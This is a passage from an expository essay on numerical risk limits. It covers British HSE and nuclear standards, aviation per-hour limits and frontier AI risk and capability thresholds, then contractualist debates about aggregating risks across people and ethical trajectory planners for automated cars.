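These comparisons show which risks people put up with, which may not be the risks they would choose. A miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby. HSE partly recognizes this by distinguishing between tolerating a risk and accepting it. People who tolerate a risk live with it to get some benefit, and expect others to keep reviewing it and reduce it where they can.

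According to HSE, the upper limits "rarely bite" in practice. In construction, for example, the death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. The ALARP duty affects far more decisions. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots exposes each of 100,000 pedestrians to a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death, so that one death a year is expected. A better sensor would halve the risk. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the sensor is worth £1 million a year. The company may refuse to fit it only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to this benefit, so it must fit the sensor at £800,000 a year and probably also at £1.5 million, but may refuse at £100 million.

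This framework combines two of the moral approaches to thresholds. The upper limit protects each person regardless of the benefit to others, while the ALARP rule weighs costs against benefits. The combination doesn't resolve every conflict. In Hansson's gas leak example, the repairman's risk of 0.9 and each neighbour's risk of 0.001 both exceed the relevant limit, which implies that the factory should have been designed differently but doesn't determine what to do once the leak has started.

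The business that creates a risk has to control it, and inspectors can order improvements or stop the work. Some very hazardous activities need consent in advance. HSE says on its website that the framework has not changed and that HSE still relies on it.

### Nuclear power: 1 in 100,000 a year

For new nuclear power stations, HSE adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for the risk of death to any member of the public. The figure came from Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point. HSE accepted it because engineers could broadly achieve and measure it, but kept the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for large industrial plants in general.

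Barnes also suggested an average limit of 1 in 5,000 for workers, but HSE did not adopt it as a regulatory standard. An average depends on who is counted. If 100 workers at a plant each face a risk of 1 in 1,000, including 400 office staff who face none brings the average down to 1 in 5,000. Similarly, a company could lower the average risk per pedestrian by counting people who never encounter its robots.

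The operator estimates the risk by probabilistic safety analysis, which traces the sequences of faults that could release radioactive material. It takes the failure rates of components from similar equipment elsewhere. Human error is harder to include because rates exist for slips and lapses but not for serious misunderstandings like the one at Three Mile Island, where operators switched off the emergency cooling. HSE concluded that good design could keep such factors from raising the probability of a large release more than tenfold, which is still a wide margin of error for a calculation meant to support a precise limit.

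Inspectors therefore also examined operating procedures and management before granting a licence, and neither the industry nor government departments could normally interfere with their decision. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now does this work. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety report for a new reactor design, compares the calculated risks with the regulator's numerical targets. Meeting the targets is only part of the case that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. ONR has put a new edition of its principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), out for consultation.

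### Per hour, per year and per person

The limit of one in a billion can't be compared directly with Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, because the first applies to one failure condition during one flight hour and the second to one person during one year. To compare them, suppose an aeroplane has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit and each fatal to everyone on board. Their combined risk is then 1 in 10 million per flight hour.

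| Who or what bears the risk | Flight hours a year | Probability of a fatal accident in a year |
|---|---|---|
| An occasional passenger | 20 | 1 in 500,000 |
| A pilot | 800 | 1 in 12,500 |
| One aeroplane | 3,000 | About 1 in 3,300 |

The same standard gives the passenger twice the risk that Britain treats as broadly acceptable, and the pilot less than a tenth of the limit for workers. A fleet of 1,000 such aeroplanes would have about one fatal accident every three years. (These are not forecasts, and the FAA warns that its values are not goals for accident rates.)

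A robot company that promised "aviation-level safety" would have to specify whether its limit on risk per hour covers all causes of death together or each kind of failure separately. If 10,000 robots each work ten hours a day, the fleet works 36.5 million hours a year. If the risk of killing someone is one in a billion per hour from all causes together, the fleet would kill one person about every 27 years. If the company instead allowed that risk for each of 100 kinds of failure, the fleet could kill nearly four people a year.

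### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The limits proposed for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose AI models, are less direct. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two main kinds. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm, as the limits in aviation and nuclear power do. A *capability threshold* is an ability, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon, that requires extra safeguards once a model has it.

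Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but how dangerous a capability is also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a risk threshold first and using it to set the capability threshold. A *risk model*, which describes the steps from a capability to the harm, connects the two thresholds.

Suppose regulators decide that a new model may add at most 1 percentage point to the yearly probability of a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital network. Analysts estimate that 100 criminal groups will try, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If the model doubled each group's chance, the probability of at least one successful attack would rise from about 1 percent to 2 percent. The capability threshold is therefore roughly the level of hacking skill at which the model would double a group's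 chance of success.

The risk model also indicates how strong the safeguards must be. A more capable AI model might raise each group's chance to 6 in 10,000, which would add almost 5 percentage points. Safeguards that deny the model's help to 80 of the 100 groups would cut the increase to just under 1 point. But if there were 500 groups and the safeguards still denied help to four in five, the increase would be more than 4 points. Tests of the AI model alone could not reveal this difference, because neither the model nor its safeguards would have changed.

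For now, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. A company also has an incentive to produce a low estimate if a high one would delay its product. One remedy they mention is to give each step of the risk model to a different assessor, so that nobody can easily adjust the final figure. They still see an advantage in setting a threshold beforehand, because this makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

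If the limit applies only to the risk that a model adds, the regulator also has to set a fixed baseline, such as the risk without any frontier models. Otherwise, a company may argue that its model adds no risk because its competitors' models already offer the same help. Each company could make this argument about the others, and the total risk would keep rising while all of them complied with the limit.

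### What companies and the EU have adopted

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds as estimates of risk or as capabilities. Koessler and colleagues found that, as of June 2024, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds, but mostly considered whether a capability could cause a disaster, not how likely it was to.

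*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 versions of the three companies' frameworks still use capability thresholds. The companies also commit to pausing development or deployment if a model crosses a threshold and they can't provide adequate safeguards. None of these frameworks sets a maximum probability of harm, so an outsider can check whether a company followed its own procedure, but not whether the risk it accepted was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

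The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to manage "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company that signs the code must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk in terms of the model's capabilities, and may also include estimates of risk. The company must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. The code sets no maximum probability, so each company chooses its own limit.

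### Who should set the limit?

Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society on this question in autumn 2024. The experts rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
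| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The British limits arose in a way closest to the third option from the bottom, governments alone, although HSE consulted the public and drew on two inquiries. The experts probably distrust companies mainly because of the conflict of interest, since they agreed strongly (1.54) that it can influence the choice of thresholds. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds.

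The survey is limited evidence because many of the experts belonged to a network that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and nobody asked them directly whether thresholds are a good idea. Their ratings also can't give authority to a panel. A panel may represent pedestrians or hospital patients better than a ministry does, but somebody still has to choose its members and enforce its decision. HSE held that the people who bear a risk should have a say in the final judgement, informed by the best technical advice available. That requires publishing a number, or at least an account of the risk.

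The experts were less decided about how to choose the threshold. They gave mild support to expert opinion (0.63), existing thresholds from other dangerous industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and were neutral about using the risks that people accept in everyday life (−0.02). But HSE's limits come largely from risks that people already accepted at work and on the road, so anyone who copies those limits relies on the method the experts were neutral about.

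### Borrowing numbers for AI

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, people from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers and officials to discuss whether AI could have similar thresholds. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records two main reservations. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from. They are also general-purpose, so it is hard to foresee how people will use them. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when regulators began to discuss thresholds for it.

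The reply is partly right, but a new reactor consisted largely of parts such as pumps and valves whose failure rates engineers could estimate from other plants. Nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. New aircraft are closer to new reactors in this respect. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply the limit of one in a billion to electric air taxis that carry passengers over crowded areas, but that number depends on the assumption of 100 catastrophic failure conditions, which was made for large airliners.

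A second difference is that AI systems face adversaries. The FAA intends its numbers only for hazards that engineers can control statistically. A hydraulic pump's failure rate doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but an attacker can try thousands of prompts until one gets past an AI system's safeguards. Attackers will also look for a wording that fools two filters at once, so multiplying the filters' failure rates, as engineers do for hydraulic systems, could greatly understate the risk.

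AI systems also change more often than aircraft. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aeroplane, the FAA requires at least an assessment of whether the earlier safety analysis still applies. AI developers could adopt the same rule, but a small change in training can affect behaviour in unrelated tasks. A company that updates its model every few weeks would therefore have to repeat much of the analysis each time.

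AI companies can adopt these industries' safety practices more easily than their numbers. A company can sort an agent's possible failures by severity and demand stronger evidence that the worst ones will be prevented, even if it can't calculate their probabilities. It can require that no single mistake by the agent leads to a disaster. An independent body can decide whether to approve the system before release, as nuclear inspectors do, and can reject a risk estimate that the company can't support.

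A numerical limit on brake failure makes sense for a delivery robot because brakes have failure records. The rule for escape slides is a better model for an agent that answers mail and places orders, since nobody can estimate the relevant probability. The regulator could instead require particular features, such as a spending limit that the agent cannot change and human approval for any payment that the company cannot reverse.

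## Should risks to different people be added together?

Britain's upper limit on the risk of death, 1 in 10,000 a year, applies to each member of the public separately. A factory that endangers one neighbour and a factory that endangers a million people can both be at that limit, but the first will probably kill nobody, while the second will kill about 100 people a year. Most people would call the second worse. The obvious explanation is that risks to different people add up, but many moral philosophers object to adding them.

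### Three limits on the same risk

If pⱼ is the risk to person j, designers can limit the risk to the most exposed person, the probability that anyone gets hurt, or the expected number of people hurt:

max pⱼ ≤ ε₁

P(at least one person harmed) ≤ ε₂

Σ pⱼ ≤ d

An example from McCarthy, which Smith retells, shows how far the risk to each person can differ from the total risk. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. He can pour it into a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then face a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm, or into a river, where each of a million people downstream would face a 1 in a million risk.

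| | Pond | River |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the most exposed person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Probability that anyone is harmed | 0.1% | About 63% |
| Expected number of people harmed | 0.001 | 1 |

The 63 percent comes from the usual formula for combining independent risks, though Smith's article prints 64 percent. A limit of 1 in 100,000 for each person forbids the pond and permits the river, even though the river is expected to harm 1,000 times as many people. Either of the other limits, set at 0.01, would forbid the river and permit the pond.

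Smith uses the case to argue against the High Risk Thesis, because each person's risk on the river may fall below the thesis's threshold. McCarthy holds that every risk infringes a right, and on this view the river involves a million infringements and the pond one. If each infringement counts in proportion to its risk, adding them up amounts to using Σ pⱼ.

### A comet over California

The second and third limits give the same result for the pond and the river, but they can give different results in other cases. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) discusses a series of cases by the philosopher Michael Otsuka in which a comet is bringing a deadly germ to the United States. The government can stop it in two ways. One would cause Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, to lose a leg. The other would endanger the forty million people of California, and the cases differ only in how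 it endangers them.

In Dust, a cloud of dust will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that is. In Wheel, a roulette wheel picks a Californian at random and kills that person. In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian, and each gun has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing. Steuwer adds Gas, in which a gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone in the state.

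| | Risk to each Californian | Probability of any death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 in 40 million, as far as anyone knows | 100% | 1 |
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 63% | 1 |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 |

In Guns, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody dies and a 26 percent chance that two or more people do. Under a limit on the probability of any death, Guns therefore counts as safer than Wheel, and Gas as almost harmless. The philosopher Victor Tadros defends this kind of preference. Suppose one option will certainly kill one person, while another has a 75 percent chance of killing somebody, including a 25 percent chance of killing two. Both have one expected death, but Tadros would choose the second because he sees a special reason to avoid making a death certain. Steuwer replies that a person's death is no less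 bad for them when somebody else dies too. That seems right, and it counts against relying only on a limit on the probability of any death.

### The case against simple addition

If one death is worse than a lost leg and the government adds up expected harm, it should take Bob's leg in all four cases. The best-known objection to adding comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In his example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. If his pain counts as 1,000 units of harm and each viewer's missed fifteen minutes counts as 0.001, then more than a million viewers outweigh him, and he has to wait until the match ends. Scanlon and most of his readers think this is plainly wrong.

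One might answer that the government should add deaths only to deaths. Rüger (2018) points out in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that when many people face a small risk of death, one of them may suffer the full harm, whereas no viewer can lose more than part of a match. But this can't mean that any risk of death, however small, outranks every lesser harm. Steuwer argues that it would be strange to spoil the match for a million people to spare one person a 1 in 40 million risk of dying. He prefers to add up complaints only when each is serious enough to be relevant to the opposing complaint.

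A specification can avoid much of this difficulty by totalling each kind of harm separately. With separate caps on expected deaths and minor annoyances, the viewers' annoyances can't be added up to outweigh the harm to Jones, and the cap on deaths still allows tiny risks of death. But the agent still has to choose among the actions that meet both caps, and if it does so by maximising a total, it faces Scanlon's problem again.

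Scanlon's alternative is *contractualism*, the view that an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it would be one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and the strongest individual complaint normally decides the matter. Where the outcome is uncertain, contractualists disagree about whose complaint counts and at what strength. Their answers lead to different decisions about Bob:

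| Should Bob lose his leg? | Dust | Wheel | Guns | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up expected harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ex ante contractualism (Frick) | No | No | No | No |
| Ex post contractualism | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Steuwer's objective version | Yes | No | No | No |

### What each person stands to lose

In Johann Frick's *ex ante contractualism*, the strength of each person's complaint depends on how the decision affects their prospects, given what anyone knows at the time. Bob is certain to lose a leg, while each Californian faces a tiny risk of death, so Bob has the strongest complaint in every case.

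Frick's main argument uses a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. Vaccine 1 saves them all but paralyses one leg of each child. Vaccine 2 has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving each child completely healthy, and otherwise the child dies. Rüger gives full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, so Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to each child and Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99. A doctor with only one patient would choose Vaccine 2. If a second child needs the same choice, the doctor has no reason to decide differently, and the same goes for the other 999,998. About 1,000 children will die, but the doctor can tell every family that the choice was the best one for their child.

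The view forbids a third vaccine that is certain to save 999,000 children and fail for 1,000 others whose names the doctor knows. Those 1,000 would have no chance of being saved, so their complaint is far stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg.

Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on whether anyone knows who the victim will be. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either shoot at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or at the other 25, whose reinforced glass will stop the bullets but leave each hostage permanently disfigured, with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. Contractualists would save Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view then implies that he should shoot at the weak box,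 even though this is still certain to kill someone. Similarly, a robot in a loading bay can, by leaving its camera off, satisfy a limit on its own credence that it will cause harm.

An objection about numbers is at least as serious for a specification. Suppose Jones is now a miner trapped underground, and rescuing him would use up money that could reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 percent for each of 100 other miners. Frick would rescue him because no other miner has a complaint as strong as his, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners it would save 20, and Jones's complaint would still be the strongest. Frick concedes that his view goes too far at some point and that the total loss of life must be considered separately. A limit on max pⱼ doesn't account for the total either, so it permits the action in the river example however many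 people live downstream.

### What the eventual victim could say

*Ex post contractualists* also decide before knowing the outcome, but they give full weight to the complaint of whoever will turn out to be the victim. Scanlon originally held this view but, according to Rüger, changed his position in response to Frick's work. Otsuka and Rüger still defend versions of it. In Wheel, somebody will certainly die, and on this view that person's complaint is stronger than Bob's, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

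This standard is difficult to accept because it forbids a great deal. If a million children receive Vaccine 2, at least one will almost certainly die, so the standard seems to require Vaccine 1, even though it would leave every child with a paralysed leg. The standard might also forbid air travel, construction and most other activities that expose many people to small risks.

Steuwer shows that the result can depend on who makes the decision. Suppose a pollutant in California's groundwater will make every resident lose a little finger. A chemical can neutralise it, but each resident then has an independent 1 in 40 million chance of dying. If the state decides, the probability of at least one death is 63 percent, which may be enough to rule the chemical out. If the counties decide separately, a county of 450,000 people faces a probability of only about 1.1 percent and may go ahead. All the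 counties could therefore release the chemical even if the state could not, and every resident would face the same risk either way. A limit on the probability that anyone gets hurt has the same defect, because a robot company could meet it by splitting its fleet among enough subsidiaries.

Discounting the victim's complaint when a death is uncertain doesn't solve the problem. In Gas, the worst-off Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, so the discounted complaint is tiny and the government may release the gas. But the expected number of deaths is the same as in Wheel. Ex post contractualists can treat the two cases alike only by adding up forty million small complaints, which they refused to do for the television viewers.

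### Doomed victims and unlucky ones

Steuwer accepts Frick's ex ante approach but replaces credence with chance. In Dust, the Californian with the predisposition is already a particular person, whose chance of death is 100 percent. That person's complaint is no weaker because the government doesn't know who they are. In Wheel, nobody has a 100 percent chance of dying before the wheel spins. Steuwer calls the victim in Dust doomed and the victim in Wheel luckless, and thinks only the luckless one can be told that things might have gone the other way.

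Steuwer supports the distinction with a wartime story that may not be true. At an air base in the Pacific, bomber pilots had only a 1 in 4 chance of surviving their missions. Sending half of them on one-way flights, with more bombs and less fuel, would have let the other half live. The base rejected the plan, and he thinks this was right because the plan would have doomed some of the pilots.

This example also suggests the strongest objection to his view. Out of 100 pilots, about 75 would die under the old system and 50 under the plan. Before anyone drew lots, every pilot had a better chance of surviving under the plan. Avoiding doomed victims therefore means that about 25 more pilots die, and it is hard to see why a pilot should prefer the greater risk just because nobody has settled in advance who will die. Steuwer does allow that a large enough number of victims can override his principle.

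Critics also doubt that such chances exist, since the laws of physics may determine everything that happens. Steuwer replies that the chances that matter are those at the level where people act. A person can choose to toss a coin but can't choose the exact force that would make it land heads. Even so, on his view, the case for a vaccine depends on whether its rare deaths come from random mutations or from a gene that some patients carry, and a regulator may not know which.

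Designers can learn from Dust without accepting its whole theory. Suppose a robot's average risk of injuring a pedestrian is one in a million because its detector works for nearly everyone, but it often misses wheelchairs. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair and wheelchair users bear all the risk, their risk is 1 in 1,000. A limit on risk to the most exposed person should apply to that figure, even if the company doesn't know who the wheelchair users on the robot's route are.

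### Counting the harm and the risk

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two approaches. A person can object to the harm they suffered, without discounting it for having been unlikely, and also to having had to live under a risk, and these two complaints add up. A child with a paralysed leg after Vaccine 1 can object to the injury and to a policy that made the injury certain. A child who dies after Vaccine 2 can object to the death and to a risk of 1 in 1,000.

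With Rüger's values, the loss of a leg's use is 2 and the loss of life is 10. If each risk counts as k times its expected loss, Suikkanen's method favours Vaccine 2 when

2 + 2k > 10 + 0.01k,

so k has to be just over 4. Nothing in the theory explains why a risk should weigh four times as much as the loss it leads one to expect. Suikkanen grants that some version of his view will fit any verdict one finds plausible, because the strength of risk-based complaints is left open. This lets the theory avoid counterexamples, but it also means that designers can't derive a threshold from it. There is some double counting as well, since the paralysis is certain and counts once as a harm and again as a risk. Bowen raised a similar difficulty about the person whose electric shock counted as 150 units instead of 100.

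### Paying those who get hurt

The dispute also affects what people are owed when a permitted risk injures them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm when a piece of an aeroplane falls on him. Ten million people live under flight paths and get no benefit from air travel, and each has a one in a million lifetime risk of such an injury. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person who is injured, or they could pay 50 cents to everyone at risk and nothing extra to those who are injured.

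Both schemes cost $5 million on average, and both are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so ex ante contractualists have no reason to prefer the first. If the airlines raised the flat payment to a dollar, ex ante contractualists would have to prefer the second, even though Jeb would get only a dollar for his arm. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

One could object that people dislike risk and would rather be insured. Endörfer answers that they would accept a larger flat payment instead, such as $10,000. For ten million people, that would cost $100 billion rather than $5 million, which the passengers could reasonably refuse to pay. His answer works better if a few dollars would be enough, as they might be for a risk this small. The general duty to help people in need doesn't resolve the objection either, because it may require driving someone to the hospital but not paying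 for an artificial arm or lost earnings.

If victims receive full compensation, ex post contractualism becomes much less restrictive, because Jeb's remaining complaint is weaker than that of travellers who would have to give up flying. But money can't compensate the dead, and Endörfer accepts that some activities with foreseeable deaths would have to stop or change. Compensation also doesn't make every act permissible. For example, it would still be wrong to fire a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, even if the shooter paid the medical bills.

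This suggests that a robot company, as well as meeting the limit on risk, should have insurance or reserves that cover the injuries it expects to cause. The man who broke his wrist on the slow robot's bumper would then have a claim, even though the robot complied with its specification.

### Headaches, deaths and a circle

The philosopher Alastair Norcross uses three events to show how hard it is to rank harms to different people consistently. In A, one person dies prematurely. In B, five million people have moderate headaches. In C, five million people each run a one in a million risk of dying. According to Beckers and colleagues, Norcross claims that most people would rank A as worse than any number of headaches, and so worse than B. B seems worse than C, because people with headaches will drive to buy medicine, which carries about the same risk of dying as C. But C seems worse than A if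 the risk comes from a poisonous gas over a city, because five people are expected to die, and this makes the ranking circular.

Beckers and colleagues reply that C stands for two different situations. They argue that people know driving from experience and treat its danger as zero, but give too much weight to the danger of a strange and frightening gas. So the two versions of C have different weighted harms, and there is no circle.

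That may explain the judgements, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because five people are expected to die in both versions. Apart from any misjudged probabilities, the stories also differ in who benefits. Each driver accepts a risk to cure their own headache, whereas the people in the city get nothing in return for breathing the gas. A defender of adding risks together would reject a different judgement in the circle, that one death is worse than any number of headaches.

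Beckers and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Heidari and others to score a policy by

w(p₁) + w(p₂) + … + w(pₙ),

where w is the weight people give to a probability. Heidari and others choose a function that overweights small probabilities and underweights larger ones, and find that policies adopted in practice often seem to minimise this total. The choice of function determines whether it is better to spread a risk or to concentrate it. Suppose certain harm has a weight of 1 and a risk of 1 in 1,000 has a weight of 0.002. Giving that risk to 1,000 people then scores 2, while certainly harming one person scores 1, so concentrating the risk looks better. But many people find it especially troubling to single out one victim. A function that matched this feeling would have to underweight small risks.

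A more direct remedy is to penalize unfair distribution. Beckers and colleagues add up the harm to everyone, then add a fixed amount α if the average harm in some group exceeds the population average by more than β. Designers have to list the groups in advance, which can be ethnic groups, the residents of one neighbourhood, or even all sets of up to five people.

Suppose two delivery plans each cause 100 units of expected harm a year in a town of 100,000 people. One spreads the harm evenly, at 0.001 units per person. The other puts it all on a district of 1,000 people, at 0.1 units each. With β at 0.01 and α at 50, the even plan scores 100 and the concentrated one 150.

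A fixed penalty has two weaknesses. Once a plan has triggered it, concentrating the harm further adds no further penalty. It also can't make one death outweigh any number of headaches, although Beckers and colleagues suggest it might if the person who dies is treated as a group of one. If a death counts as 10,000 units, a headache as 1 and the penalty α is a million, then just over 1.01 million headaches are worse than the death. A penalty that grew with the excess would fix the first weakness. Fixing the second would require an infinite penalty or an outright ban.

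### A car that shares out risk

An automated car redistributes risk whenever it changes its position on the road. If it moves left to give a cyclist more room, it comes closer to oncoming traffic. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that makes such choices explicitly.

The planner generates many paths. For every road user on every path, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps the highest value along the path. The harm depends on speed, mass, the angle of impact and whether a vehicle protects the person, but not on age or sex. The planner allows paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk only if no other path is available. From the rest, it picks the one with the best combined score for risk, travel time and comfort.

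The overall measure of risk has several parts. One is the average risk to all road users, which amounts to adding their risks together. Another is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which penalises inequality. A third is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. A fourth gives less weight to people responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.

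The equality part can make the planner prefer a path that raises one person's risk and lowers nobody's. Suppose the only people involved are a passenger with a risk of 0.001 and a cyclist with a risk of 0.010. The average is 0.0055 and the difference is 0.009, so with equal weights the cost is 0.0145. Now suppose another path raises the passenger's risk to 0.005 and leaves the cyclist's unchanged. The average rises to 0.0075, but the difference falls to 0.005, so the cost drops to 0.0125. If the paths are otherwise equal, the planner will choose the second one. With two road users, designers can prevent this by giving equality less than half the weight of the average.

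Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights and without the responsibility part. They compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar with the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others was markedly lower with the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The total harm to other road users in accidents was about the same with both planners, though there were few accidents to compare. The researchers tested the other parts of the ethical planner only together, so the results don't show whether the concern for equality or for the worst-off added anything to minimising the average.

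Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise this planner for estimating everyone's risk from the car's perspective alone. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has enough room to cut in, but the other driver can't predict the move. Their own planner also estimates how uncertain others are about what the car will do. It can minimise the car's risk, the risk to others, or both with equal weight.

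In 683 simulated scenarios, giving equal weight to the car's risk and other road users' risk reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent compared with the selfish setting, and raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent. Considering only the others gave the worst overall result, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer. The equal-weight setting simply adds the risks, with no separate term for equality, and it still protected other people better than the selfish setting did. Tolksdorf and colleagues did not run the earlier planner for comparison, and they chose the other drivers' levels of uncertainty by hand. In both studies, the simulated traffic didn't react to the car, so the simulations leave out much of what makes real driving dangerous.

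### When many people die at once

A limit on expected deaths treats one accident that kills fifty people like fifty accidents that kill one person each. Safety engineers who want to distinguish them use an *F–N curve*, which shows how often per year (F) accidents kill N or more people. A limit then takes the form of a line that the curve must not cross:

F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ.

C is the highest permitted frequency of fatal accidents of any size, and the exponent a determines how much stricter the limit is for larger ones. Suppose the two options from earlier, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death and a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty, are yearly risks. If C is 0.001 and a is 1, an accident that kills fifty may happen at most once in 50,000 years, so both options pass. If a is 2, it may happen at most once in 2.5 million years, so the second option fails, even though it has half as many expected deaths as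 the first. Choosing a therefore means deciding how much extra caution large disasters deserve, and people who disagree with that decision can dispute the number directly.

Adding up F(N) for every N gives the expected number of deaths per year. A plant exactly on the line with a = 1, for accidents of up to 1,000 deaths, has about 0.0075 expected deaths a year, more than seven times C. Designers who want to cap expected deaths therefore need a separate limit. They also need a limit on the risk to the most exposed person, because an F–N curve looks the same whether the danger is spread across a whole city or always falls on the same street.
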